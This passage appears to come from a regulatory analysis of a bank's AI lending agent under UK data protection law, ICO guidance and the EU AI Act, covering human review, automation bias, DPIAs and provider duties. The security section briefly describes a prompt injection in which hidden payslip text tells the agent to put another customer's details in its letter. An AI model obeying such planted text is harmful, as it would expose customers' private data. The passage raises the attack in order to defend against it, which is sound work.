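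So one process can produce both kinds of decision, and the people it rejects are the least likely to have had a proper review. The same could easily happen at a bank. Suppose the agent recommends an answer for each of the 5,000 requests it refers to staff. Staff worry about bad loans, so they read the recommended approvals closely and accept the recommended refusals with little scrutiny. The bank's written procedure would be the same for both groups, and only records of what staff did would show the difference.

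The study was small, and its employers were not a random sample. Banks also have more experience than most employers in recording decisions. But banks have the same reason to hurry, because firms buy this kind of software to save staff time.

### What has led to fines

In 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining automated credit card refusals to customers who asked. The company's system had refused several customers despite their good credit records. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated. A bank can therefore be fined for inadequate explanations even if its automated system is lawful.

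In a much larger case over the lack of human involvement, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after 171 French drivers complained, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the process. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest under European privacy law. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

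### How well people check a machine's answers

People tend to defer to a machine's answer even when they could tell that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it directly affects whether a human review is effective.

The experiment closest to the lending agent comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, which gives a bank little reason to rely on staff to notice unfair treatment.

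Training people to use AI may not stop them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group got sound advice in every case, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. Because only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the drop in those cases was probably about twice the average gap of 11.6 percentage points.

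Experience makes reviewers somewhat less likely to follow an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the AI rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A bank that has its newest staff review an agent's decisions is therefore likely to catch fewer of the agent's mistakes.

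The design of the review screen can also affect how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Requiring some of them to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error led them to accept more wrong suggestions. Many review screens similarly let reviewers agree with one click but make them fill in a box to disagree. The bank could ask for a short written reason in both cases.

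None of these studies followed bank staff doing their real jobs, where a mistake might have consequences for them. Staff also see hundreds of similar cases and get bored, which could make them perform worse than people in a short experiment. The bank would therefore have to measure its own reviewers' performance.

### Evidence that a review was real

The bank can collect evidence on four aspects of the reviewers' work, each with an obvious way to go wrong.

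| What to show | Useful evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Cases in which a reviewer overruled the agent without a manager's approval | Targets that penalise staff for disagreeing |
| Information | A log of the documents the reviewer opened | A screen with only the agent's summary |
| Time | The time spent on each case, split by recommended answer | An average that hides hurried refusals |
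| Overturned decisions | The share of recommendations that staff changed, and results from test cases with known errors | A rate close to zero that nobody has investigated |

The time spent on each case is easy to calculate and can cast serious doubt on whether a human properly reviewed it. A reviewer who handles 400 cases in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, with no breaks. In that time the reviewer would have to open the file, read the payslips, compare income with spending, consider the agent's recommendation and record a decision. Someone might manage this for a simple case, but it's hard to believe that they managed it 400 times in a day.

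The average can also hide the problem the ICO found in recruitment. If the reviewer spends 79 seconds on each of 300 recommended approvals and 15 seconds on each of 100 recommended refusals, the average is still 63 seconds. No regulator has set a minimum time, and a slow review is not necessarily a careful one, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read three payslips in 15 seconds.

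The rate of overturned decisions is harder to interpret. Suppose staff change 50 of the agent's 5,000 recommendations in a month, or 1%. They may have caught all of 50 mistakes or only a fifth of 250. To estimate how many they miss, the bank can add deliberately wrong recommendations to the reviewers' queue, using closed cases so that no customer is affected. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their 50 changes imply that the agent made about 83 mistakes, of which 33 got through. This assumes that all 50 changes were correct and that the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones. The estimate is therefore rough, but it is still far better evidence than a statement that all staff have completed their training.

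The bank should decide in advance what result would require action. If reviewers caught only 20 of the 100, the bank would struggle to argue that they exercised real control, and it should probably treat the referred cases as automated decisions until the reviews improved.

### Admitting that the decision is automated

Having a person properly review every decision would be expensive. Five reviewers could handle the day's roughly 1,670 requests if they spent 63 seconds on each. A real review would more plausibly take ten minutes, so the bank would need about 40 reviewers on duty every day and would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

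It would be cheaper for the UK parent to accept that the agent makes the decisions and to provide the safeguards. Customers could then ask for human intervention, meaning a review after the decision by someone who can change it. If 4% of the 15,000 customers declined each month ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes, the work would take 200 hours a month, or between one and two full-time staff. The bank would have to respond to each request within a month, or within three months if the request is complex or the customer has made several.

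These reviews must be as real as any others, so the evidence in the table applies to them too. The ICO's draft says that if reviewers regularly change challenged decisions, the system itself may have a problem. A jump in the reversal rate from 10% to 30% after an update would be a good reason to examine the update. It would not mean that 30% of all refusals were wrong, because the customers who complain are not typical.

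For most of the agent's work in the UK, the bank seems better off admitting that the decisions are automated. This is cheaper, and the bank can prove the claim. A bank that insists its staff take every decision, when its logs show they spend 15 seconds on each refusal, has probably also failed to provide the safeguards because it thought it didn't need them. The EU subsidiary can admit automation only if it has a ground under Article 22.

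### Many small steps and one refusal

An agent makes all this harder because it reaches one refusal through a series of smaller judgements, and a person may be involved in some of them. Suppose a customer earns £2,400 a month and pays £400 of it into a savings account at another bank. The agent:

1. reads the customer's statements;
2. labels the £400 as a loan repayment;
3. calculates that the customer has £300 a month to spare, when the right figure is £700;
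4. compares this with the bank's minimum of £500;
5. recommends a refusal, with a short summary.

The reviewer, a member of staff, reads the summary, sees £300 against a minimum of £500, and agrees with the recommendation. The reviewer may have had full authority, good training and ten minutes for the review, but the mistake was in step 2 and the summary did not mention savings. On the ICO's criteria the review probably fails, because the reviewer did not consider the data behind the recommendation. For the review to pass, the reviewer would need to see the statement with the £400 marked, and the log should show that they opened it.

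Moving the person to an earlier step does not help much. If staff checked the labels in step 2 and the agent then refused the request by itself, the refusal would still be solely automated, because staff would only have supplied data. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. The bank should start from the customer's outcome and work backwards to the last point where someone could have changed it.

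Some refusals never appear as refusals in the bank's figures. The agent might ask for a document three times and then close the request as incomplete, so the customer gets no increase and no letter about how to challenge the decision. The ICO defines a decision broadly as a conclusion reached after some analysis that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. If the agent judged that the customer's documents were not good enough, closing the request was probably a decision. If it only applied a fixed rule, such as closing any request without a payslip after 30 days, the person who wrote the rule arguably made the decision. The bank should count requests closed as incomplete alongside refusals and check a sample of them.

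The ICO's draft says a firm should use a system with an audit trail of the key decision points and the factors considered at each. For this refusal, the trail would include the £400 payment, its label and the £500 rule. The letter to the customer should use those entries, because a language model's account of its reasons may be inaccurate. A customer who read that the bank had counted a £400 loan repayment could correct the mistake in one message.

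The ICO has not yet settled how much of this trail a firm must keep for an agent. On 8 October 2026 it opened a call for evidence on agents. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes the call as non-binding but a sign of where the regulator is likely to set limits. It contains 30 requests for evidence, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. Five concern automated decisions, including one on how logging can support compliance when decisions are made in several stages. The answers will inform the statutory code.

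## What must a firm's data protection records show about an agent?

A firm's records must show what personal data its agent uses and why, who is responsible for that use, how it could harm people, and what the firm has done to prevent the harm. The law already requires most of these records, so the bank will have versions for its credit-card business, but adding an agent makes many of them outdated. The ICO has not yet published guidance on what the new versions should contain, but it has explained in detail why it objected to one company's assessments of an AI chatbot and then accepted a later one.

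### The accountability principle

Article 5 of the GDPR, in both its UK and EU versions, requires firms to collect personal data for a specified purpose, use no more than they need, keep it accurate and secure, and delete it when the purpose no longer requires it. Under the article's accountability principle, firms are responsible for complying with these rules and must be able to demonstrate that they do. A bank whose agent handled every file properly could still be in breach if it had no records to prove it.

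In January 2026 the ICO published a report on how agents might complicate compliance. Its closing chapter, *Next steps*, describes the report as early-stage thinking that should not be treated as guidance or as a statement of what the ICO expects. But the duties the report discusses are already in force. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

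The table sets out the main records and the difficulties that agents add, most of which come from the ICO's report.

| Record | What it should cover | What an agent makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | What the firm will do with the data, whether this is necessary and proportionate, the risks to people, and the measures against them | The agent chooses some of its own steps, so the firm cannot describe them all in advance |
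| Record of processing | Purposes, types of people and data, recipients, retention periods and security | Staff can create short-lived agents that nobody registers |
| Roles and contracts | Who decides how to use the data, and who only follows instructions | One request may pass through several companies' systems |
| Purpose and data analysis | A specific purpose, and a reason for using each type of data | Wider access often makes an agent more useful |
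| Security measures | Protection that suits the risk | Attackers can target the agent's reasoning or memory |
| Procedure for customers' requests | How staff find, copy and correct a person's data | The agent may have created new data or copied it elsewhere |

The bank must complete a DPIA before launching the lending agent, because the law requires one for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions. This applies even if staff take the final decision. If the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite its measures, the bank must consult the ICO before launch, and the consultation can take up to 14 weeks.

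### Who is responsible for the data?

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions, under a contract. The UK bank is the controller of its customers' data, and the model supplier should be its processor. If the supplier also used customers' payslips to improve its models, it would become a controller for that purpose. The bank should therefore record what the supplier does with the text it receives, how long it keeps it, and whether its staff can read it.

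The EU subsidiary's position is less clear. Its contract may describe the UK parent as a processor, but if the parent chose the agent, the data and the lending rules, the two companies are probably joint controllers. The ICO considered a similar question in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) on Snapchat's My AI chatbot. It first thought that Snap's UK subsidiary was a controller, partly because the subsidiary's annual report said it earned its money mainly from advertising. The ICO changed its mind after Snap showed, among other things, that everyone involved in the decision to introduce the chatbot worked for the American parent. Minutes recording who chose the lending agent, and why, would give the bank similar evidence.

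A contract alone is unlikely to be enough. In its November report on advertising, the ICO said organisations need evidence about data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls, and should not rely only on labels or contractual assurances. It was applying existing law, so a bank should expect similar treatment. The ICO is still working out what suppliers should provide. According to Rijo, the ICO asks in its October call for evidence what developers should tell firms deploying their agents about controller and processor roles.

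### A reason for each type of data

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, the main chapter on compliance in its January report, warns firms against describing an agent's purpose broadly enough to cover anything it might do, and against giving it access to information just because it might be useful one day. The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some wanted users to choose what an agent could see and to allow it more access once it had proved reliable, while others argued that agents learn and perform better with more context from the start.

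For the lending agent, "to decide requests for higher credit limits" is a usable purpose. "To help customers manage their money" is too broad, because it would justify almost any data and nobody could check whether the agent was using too much. The bank can also test how much data the agent needs. Suppose it runs 1,000 old requests through the agent twice, once with twelve months of bank statements and once with three. If 990 decisions are the same and the longer history doesn't improve the other ten, the bank has little reason to use the extra nine months.

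A firm needs to analyse each new use of an agent separately. If the marketing team asked the agent to note which customers might want a loan, the bank would have to assess whether this use was compatible with the reason it collected the data. It would also have to update the DPIA and the record of processing.

### What the agent remembers, infers and gets wrong

The lending agent's memory lasts for only one case. If it kept information between cases, a mistake could affect many later decisions. The ICO says correcting such a mistake could be as simple as resetting a preference or as difficult as changing the model.

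Even if the agent has no lasting memory, the bank has to decide how long to keep the agent's files. Managers may want six years of evidence in case the FCA investigates, but data protection law does not allow a bank to keep everything just in case. At 50,000 requests a month, six years of files would cover 3.6 million requests. The bank could keep the figures behind each decision for six years, delete most full bank statements much sooner, and record its reason for each retention period.

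Inferences are harder to control. A bank statement may show a payment to a trade union, a donation to a mosque or a bill from a fertility clinic. An agent could infer something sensitive from these and use it, even though its purpose has nothing to do with health or religion. The ICO says firms should assess whether their agents could do this. If so, the firm needs a legal condition for using sensitive data and should make sure customers know about this use, or it could restrict the agent's ability to make such inferences.

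The bank can check for this by rerunning old requests with each union payment replaced by a gym membership payment of the same amount. If the agent's decisions change by more than their normal variation, it is probably using information it should ignore. Otherwise, the bank has some evidence for its DPIA, though only about union payments.

Errors can also spread. The ICO uses the term "cascading hallucinations" for cases where an agent invents something plausible and passes it to databases or other agents. A misreading can spread the same way. Suppose the agent that mistook £400 of savings for a loan repayment also writes "existing loan" in the customer's main profile. The mortgage team and the fraud system may then rely on that entry, with nothing to show that it came from an agent. It would be safer to store the agent's conclusions separately from verified facts and to record the source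 and date of each conclusion.

### When a customer asks for a copy or a correction

Customers can ask for a copy of their data, including what the bank has inferred about them, and can have inaccurate data corrected. The ICO expects both requests to become harder to meet as agents draw on more sources. It gives the example of a lettings company whose agent judges a tenant using incorrect information. If the agent also drew inferences from that information, the company might struggle to find the original error and everything it affected.

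In the savings example, the bank would have to correct both the credit-limit file and the main profile. It would also have to tell any outside organisation that had received the wrong information, unless this was impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It should then reconsider the refusal.

A written procedure doesn't prove that staff can do all this. The bank could plant an error in each of ten test customers' files, let the agent process them, and ask staff to find and correct every copy within the one-month deadline. If they found only 31 of 40 copies, the bank would know that its procedure did not work and could use the nine missed copies to identify which systems to fix.

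### Keeping the data secure

The bank's existing security records probably cover encryption, passwords and staff access. The ICO's report adds the risk of attacks that distort an agent's goals, manipulate its reasoning or poison its memory. For example, a payslip could contain hidden text telling the lending agent to include another customer's details in its letter. The security record should list these attacks and the control that limits each one, such as a setting that lets the agent open only the current customer's file.

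The October call for evidence includes questions about how firms keep each user's data separate and how they make logs tamper-evident, so that any later alteration can be detected. The bank can't wait for the answers, because the law already requires security appropriate to the risk.

### How the ICO judged Snap's assessments

Regulators rarely publish a detailed opinion of a company's DPIA, which makes the Snap decision useful. Snap built its chatbot, My AI, on OpenAI's language models. It launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023, three days after the date of its first DPIA, and for all UK users that April. My AI answers questions and does not change anyone's account, so it is less risky than the lending agent in that respect.

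Snap at first declined to share its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for its chatbot, My AI, calling the assessment a "live document", and the ICO had to demand it formally. In October, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) announced the ICO's provisional finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the chatbot's risks, particularly to children. The ICO proposed to stop Snap using UK users' data for My AI until it had produced an acceptable DPIA.

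Snap had written four versions by then, and it submitted a fifth in November.

| Part of the DPIA | What the early versions lacked | What Snap added |
|---|---|---|
| Description | How Snap used data for advertising, how long it kept each type, and how many people used My AI | Each step in the flow of data between Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which handled advertising, plus retention periods and user numbers |
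| Necessity and proportionality | How the chatbot differed from Snapchat's ordinary search | A comparison of the two, including whether people would reveal more to a chatbot |
| Risks | Reasons for its one-word ratings, and any analysis of handling sensitive data on a large scale | Seven risks, each with an explanation of its likelihood and severity |
| Measures | Extra protection for users aged 13 to 17 in the first two versions, although Snap had recognised that they faced greater risk | Age-appropriate responses, information for parents, and reasons for rejecting alternative measures |

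The early versions also contained plain mistakes. All four recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers, which should have led Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Snap said this was a clerical error and that it had judged the risk to be medium. The ICO accepted the explanation, which a senior executive supported in a signed statement, but observed that nobody had noticed the error in four versions. Snap had also relied on an on-screen warning not to share sensitive information, then removed it without explaining why. It restored the protection in a revised notice in December 2023.

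The ICO closed the case in May 2024 because the fifth DPIA met the legal requirements, which left no grounds for an enforcement notice. It did not decide whether Snap's retention periods or legal grounds for using the data were lawful, and it did not endorse Snap's conclusions about how people use chatbots. The ICO cited the High Court's ruling, in a case about police use of facial recognition, that a DPIA requires "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". The Court of Appeal later found the police force's DPIA deficient because it was based on the mistaken assumption that the force was complying with human rights law, so a carefully reasoned DPIA is still deficient if it gets the law wrong.

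For the lending agent, an entry such as "wrongful refusal: possible, significant, medium risk" would repeat Snap's mistake. The bank could instead report that staff re-decided 500 refused applications and disagreed with the agent on five, which suggests about 150 wrong refusals a month. It could also describe the harm to those customers and how they can challenge a decision. It should explain why it rejected the alternative of having staff check all 15,000 monthly refusals, which would take 2,500 hours a month at ten minutes each. The ICO might still think 150 too many, but it could see how the bank had reached its decision.

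Snap fixed its DPIA after launch, but a bank should not count on being able to do the same. When the ICO announced the end of the Snap case in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), it told companies to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market.

### The guidance the ICO has promised

In May 2026 the ICO (2026) told the government that its work for 2026/27 would include dedicated guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI. It had published neither by mid-November. The code will matter more, because the ICO takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law.

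Until then, the best indication of the ICO's views is probably its 37-page call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. Rijo reports that each of its six themes has a section headed "Our expectations", which makes it more useful than the January report. Eight of its 30 requests concern transparency, more than any other theme, and one is about summaries that show what an agent did and whose data it used. The ICO also acknowledges that policy alone can't solve many of the problems and that firms will need technical and organisational solutions.

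### What EU authorities have published

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published some of the most detailed advice in February 2026, in its 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* describes the AEPD as one of the first authorities to focus on agents, and says the regulator favours neither uncritical adoption nor outright rejection.

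The Spanish guidance agrees with the ICO's report on most of the risks but is more useful for preparing records. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) concludes that adding an agent to an existing process will often change how a firm uses personal data enough to warrant reassessing compliance. The bank therefore couldn't just add the agent to its old credit-card DPIA. Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* adds that the controller must design and document the data flows, and analyse each party's role when an agent uses other companies' services. If the bank's subsidiary were in Spain, it should start from this guidance. Elsewhere in the EU the guidance would carry less weight, although it interprets the same law.

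The best-known AI work by other EU authorities is less specific to agents. The 2025 recommendations from France's authority, the CNIL, mainly cover developing AI systems, including how to choose and label training data. In 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in a case about automated suspensions of drivers, not AI agents.

The European Data Protection Board issued its main opinion on AI models in December 2024, also before most of this work on agents. Under that opinion, a firm that deploys someone else's model should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer used personal data unlawfully to build it. The subsidiary can't inspect the training data, but it can ask the supplier where the data came from, check whether a court or regulator has found a breach, and record what it finds in its DPIA.

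## What do the EU AI Act and EU financial supervisors add?

The AI Act requires a fixed set of documents, tests and controls before a firm uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned. EU financial supervisors have added few rules and have mostly explained how existing financial law applies to AI. For the lending agent, the Act binds the bank's EU subsidiary and probably the UK parent.

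### Which financial uses are high-risk

Two of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act are financial. One is evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit score. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, gives examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not.

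| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person for a loan, a mortgage or a higher credit-card limit | Assessing a company from its own accounts |
| Assessing a borrower and setting the interest rate in one system | Only setting the rate, even if the system uses a credit score from elsewhere |
| Using one system for both credit decisions and capital calculations | Using a system only for capital calculations |
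| Deciding whether to offer someone life or health insurance, and at what price | Pricing car or home insurance, or checking health insurance claims |

The lending agent is clearly high-risk because the Commission names higher credit-card limits as an essential service. The Commission excludes premium credit cards and holiday loans, but a system that handles both essential and non-essential credit is still high-risk.

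Fraud detection is exempt from the credit category if it is the system's main purpose. A tool that only looks for forged payslips would be exempt from the high-risk duties, even if the bank later used its findings in a credit decision. The lending agent would still be subject to those duties if it also checked payslips for forgery. An agent that only monitors existing loans for signs of default is also outside the category, but if it started cutting customers' limits in response, it would probably be assessing their creditworthiness.

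The lending agent remains high-risk even if a human reviews its decisions. Under the GDPR, meaningful human involvement can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, but under the AI Act, human oversight is a duty that high-risk systems must meet. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting documents, but not if they profile people. The lending agent does not qualify because it profiles every customer whose income and spending it analyses.

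A bank also cannot avoid the category by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent reads the statements, another calculates spare income and a third recommends an answer, the Commission would treat them as a single system because together they influence the decision. This matches the best reading of the PRA's model risk principles, under which the bank tests the whole agent as well as its parts.

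All of this comes from draft guidelines that do not bind the courts. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The guide advises any firm that departs from the guidelines to keep a file explaining its reasons.

### What the provider must be able to show

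The Act divides obligations between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The provider has the heavier obligations and must meet most of them before launch.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the lending agent |
|---|---|
| Risk management | A regularly updated record of foreseeable harms, the measures against them and the risk that remains |
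| Data governance | An analysis of whether the data suits the subsidiary's customers and could produce biased decisions |
| Technical documentation | A description of the agent's design, parts, tests and limits, kept for ten years |
| Logging | Automatic records of what the agent does throughout its life |
| Instructions for the deployer | The agent's purpose, accuracy, known weaknesses and oversight measures |
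| Human oversight | Controls that let staff understand, overrule and stop the agent |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declared accuracy figures, and tests with faulty inputs and attacks |
| Quality management | Written procedures for design, testing, changes and incidents |
| Conformity assessment | The provider's own check against the requirements, a signed declaration, a CE mark and an entry in an EU database |

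This is a much clearer list than the FCA has given UK firms, but it doesn't specify how accurate a lending agent must be. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the figure. A supervisor can check that figure but still has to judge whether it is good enough.

The Act also helps with the problem of undisclosed training data. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to tell companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limitations, and about the type and origin of the training data. A bank would get only a description of the data, so it would still need its own tests for bias. But it would have a legal right to that description, whereas a UK bank has to negotiate for it.

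### What the deployer must be able to show

The subsidiary would have its own duties as the agent's deployer. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- give the job of oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative;
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and tell the provider if it appears dangerous;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
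- tell customers that it uses a high-risk system to help decide their requests;
- assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use.

Six months of logs would be too little for a lender, because if a customer fell into arrears after a year, the bank could no longer trace why the agent approved the higher limit. The Act requires financial firms to keep these logs with the records they already keep under financial law, so the subsidiary will usually have to keep them for longer than six months.

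Lenders and life and health insurers must carry out the fundamental rights assessment if they deploy a system in one of the two financial categories, although most private companies do not have to. The assessment must cover how and how often the firm will use the system, which groups it could harm, who will oversee it and what the firm will do if harm occurs. If 10,000 of the 50,000 monthly requests came from the subsidiary's customers, the agent would get 50 of them wrong each month at the same error rate. The assessment should describe who the people affected are likely to be and how they can complain. The subsidiary can reuse parts of its DPIA, but it must send the results of the new assessment to the authority that enforces the Act.

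Customers also gain a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The right applies even if a member of staff makes the final decision, so the subsidiary could not avoid it by adding a reviewer.

### When the bank becomes the provider

A bank that buys a finished lending agent and uses it as instructed is only a deployer. It can become the provider in three ways, which the European Commission lists in its draft:

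1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, for example by letting an agent built for credit cards decide on mortgages.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The bank in the example built its agent by combining a supplier's language model with its own tools, instructions and lending rules, so it is a provider from the start under the basic definition. The UK parent did this work, so it would probably be the provider and the subsidiary the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act applies to providers inside and outside the EU. The parent would have to appoint a representative in the EU to hold the documents and deal with the authorities.

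The third way, changing the system's purpose, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the subsidiary buys a general-purpose agent to draft emails and summarise meetings, and a loan officer starts asking it whether applicants can afford their loans. The software is the same, but the subsidiary may have changed its purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system without a risk record or any tests. The original supplier must then normally provide information and technical access. However, it does not have to hand over the documentation if it had clearly ruled out changing the product into a high-risk system, and many suppliers will have done so in their terms.

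A policy against using the office agent for credit decisions would be weak evidence that nobody uses it that way. The subsidiary could block the agent's access to loan files and search the agent's logs each month for credit questions. If it found any, it would need to stop them or begin the work the Act requires of a provider.

### Duties that existing governance can cover

EU banks already have to document their responsibilities, controls and risk procedures under banking law. The Act gives financial firms credit for this in several places:

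- **Quality management.** A provider that complies with EU financial rules on internal governance meets most of this duty automatically. It must still set up the Act's risk management system, its monitoring after launch and its procedure for reporting serious incidents.
- **Monitoring by the deployer.** Complying with the same governance rules satisfies the duty to monitor the agent.
- **Records.** The firm can keep technical documents and logs as part of its existing financial records.

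A bank with excellent governance would still have to meet the other provider duties, including testing the agent for accuracy, examining its data and completing the conformity assessment.

The quality management concession covers only financial institutions subject to EU governance rules. The UK parent follows UK rules, so if it were the provider, it probably couldn't use the concession, however similar its procedures were. The group could make the subsidiary the provider, but then the subsidiary would need real control over the agent's design and testing. A contract naming the subsidiary as provider would be unconvincing if all the engineers and test results were in London.

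### Why financial supervisors enforce the Act

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, which check products after they go on sale and can order their withdrawal. For high-risk AI used directly in financial services, this role falls by default to the authority that already supervises the firm. Lawmakers wanted consistent enforcement and wanted to avoid having two authorities examine the same credit decisions. A country may choose another authority if it ensures coordination.

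This arrangement helps supervisors spot contradictions. For example, the same authority may hold a technical file that gives an error rate of 0.5% and a report to the subsidiary's board that gives 2%. It can also request the test data and, in limited circumstances, the source code. Fines for breaching the main high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

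The European Central Bank (ECB) does not enforce the Act, but national authorities must report to it any findings that could matter to its supervision of banks' soundness. One example would be a lending agent that systematically overestimated applicants' income, which could weaken the bank's loan book as well as harm customers.

### The new dates and the missing standards

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in finance, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers signed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 8 July (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). This law is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

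| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit and insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

Systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus also clarified the scope of this grace period. An old credit-scoring model could stay exempt for years, but the lending agent probably could not, because its supplier will replace the language model and its engineers will add tools. A bank that rushed to launch an agent in November 2027 would gain little, because it would have to freeze the design to keep the exemption.

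The main reason for the delay was a lack of standards. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This is the closest thing in EU law to a rule on how much evidence is enough. An authority can still challenge the presumption, but would need a reason.

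In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. They have since finished one standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as covering quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

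For EU banks, this is the least useful standard to have first, because their governance rules already satisfy most of the quality management duty. It would help the UK parent more. Neither company yet has a harmonised standard for harder questions, such as how to test an agent's accuracy or what its logs should contain. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, called for more openness about how the standards are written.

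A bank can't wait for the remaining standards, since building and testing a high-risk agent could easily take a year. It could use the drafts as a guide and record where it departed from them. Following the drafts would not give it the presumption of conformity, but it would have much better documentation than a bank that had waited.

### How the EBA sees the overlap with banking law

Banks worried that the Act would duplicate or contradict rules they already followed. The EBA compared the Act's high-risk duties with banking and payments law, including the rules on creditworthiness checks and DORA, and published its findings on 21 November 2025. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions. It also saw no immediate need for new or revised guidelines, though it accepted that firms would need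 to do some work to fit the two frameworks together. Four days later, the European Parliament passed a resolution on AI in finance that called for proportionate rules without unnecessary burdens.

The law firm Hogan Lovells has objected that frameworks that do not contradict each other do not necessarily fit together seamlessly, and that a bank that satisfies its prudential supervisor does not automatically comply with the Act. It also warns that firms are moving towards conservative assumptions because it is unclear which statistical tools count as AI.

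Both the EBA and the law firm could be right. A bank can follow both sets of rules, but they require evidence about different things. Banking law mostly covers whether the borrower can repay and whether the bank has measured its losses, while the Act also covers whether the system discriminates. If an agent wrongly refused 4% of creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group and 1% of other creditworthy applicants, the bank's arrears figures could still look excellent because they exclude refused applicants.

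The decision not to write new guidelines spares banks more paperwork but leaves each bank to fill the gap between the two frameworks. This matters more as adoption grows. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks were using AI, although this figure includes much simpler systems than agents.

### Insurance, investment and the European Central Bank

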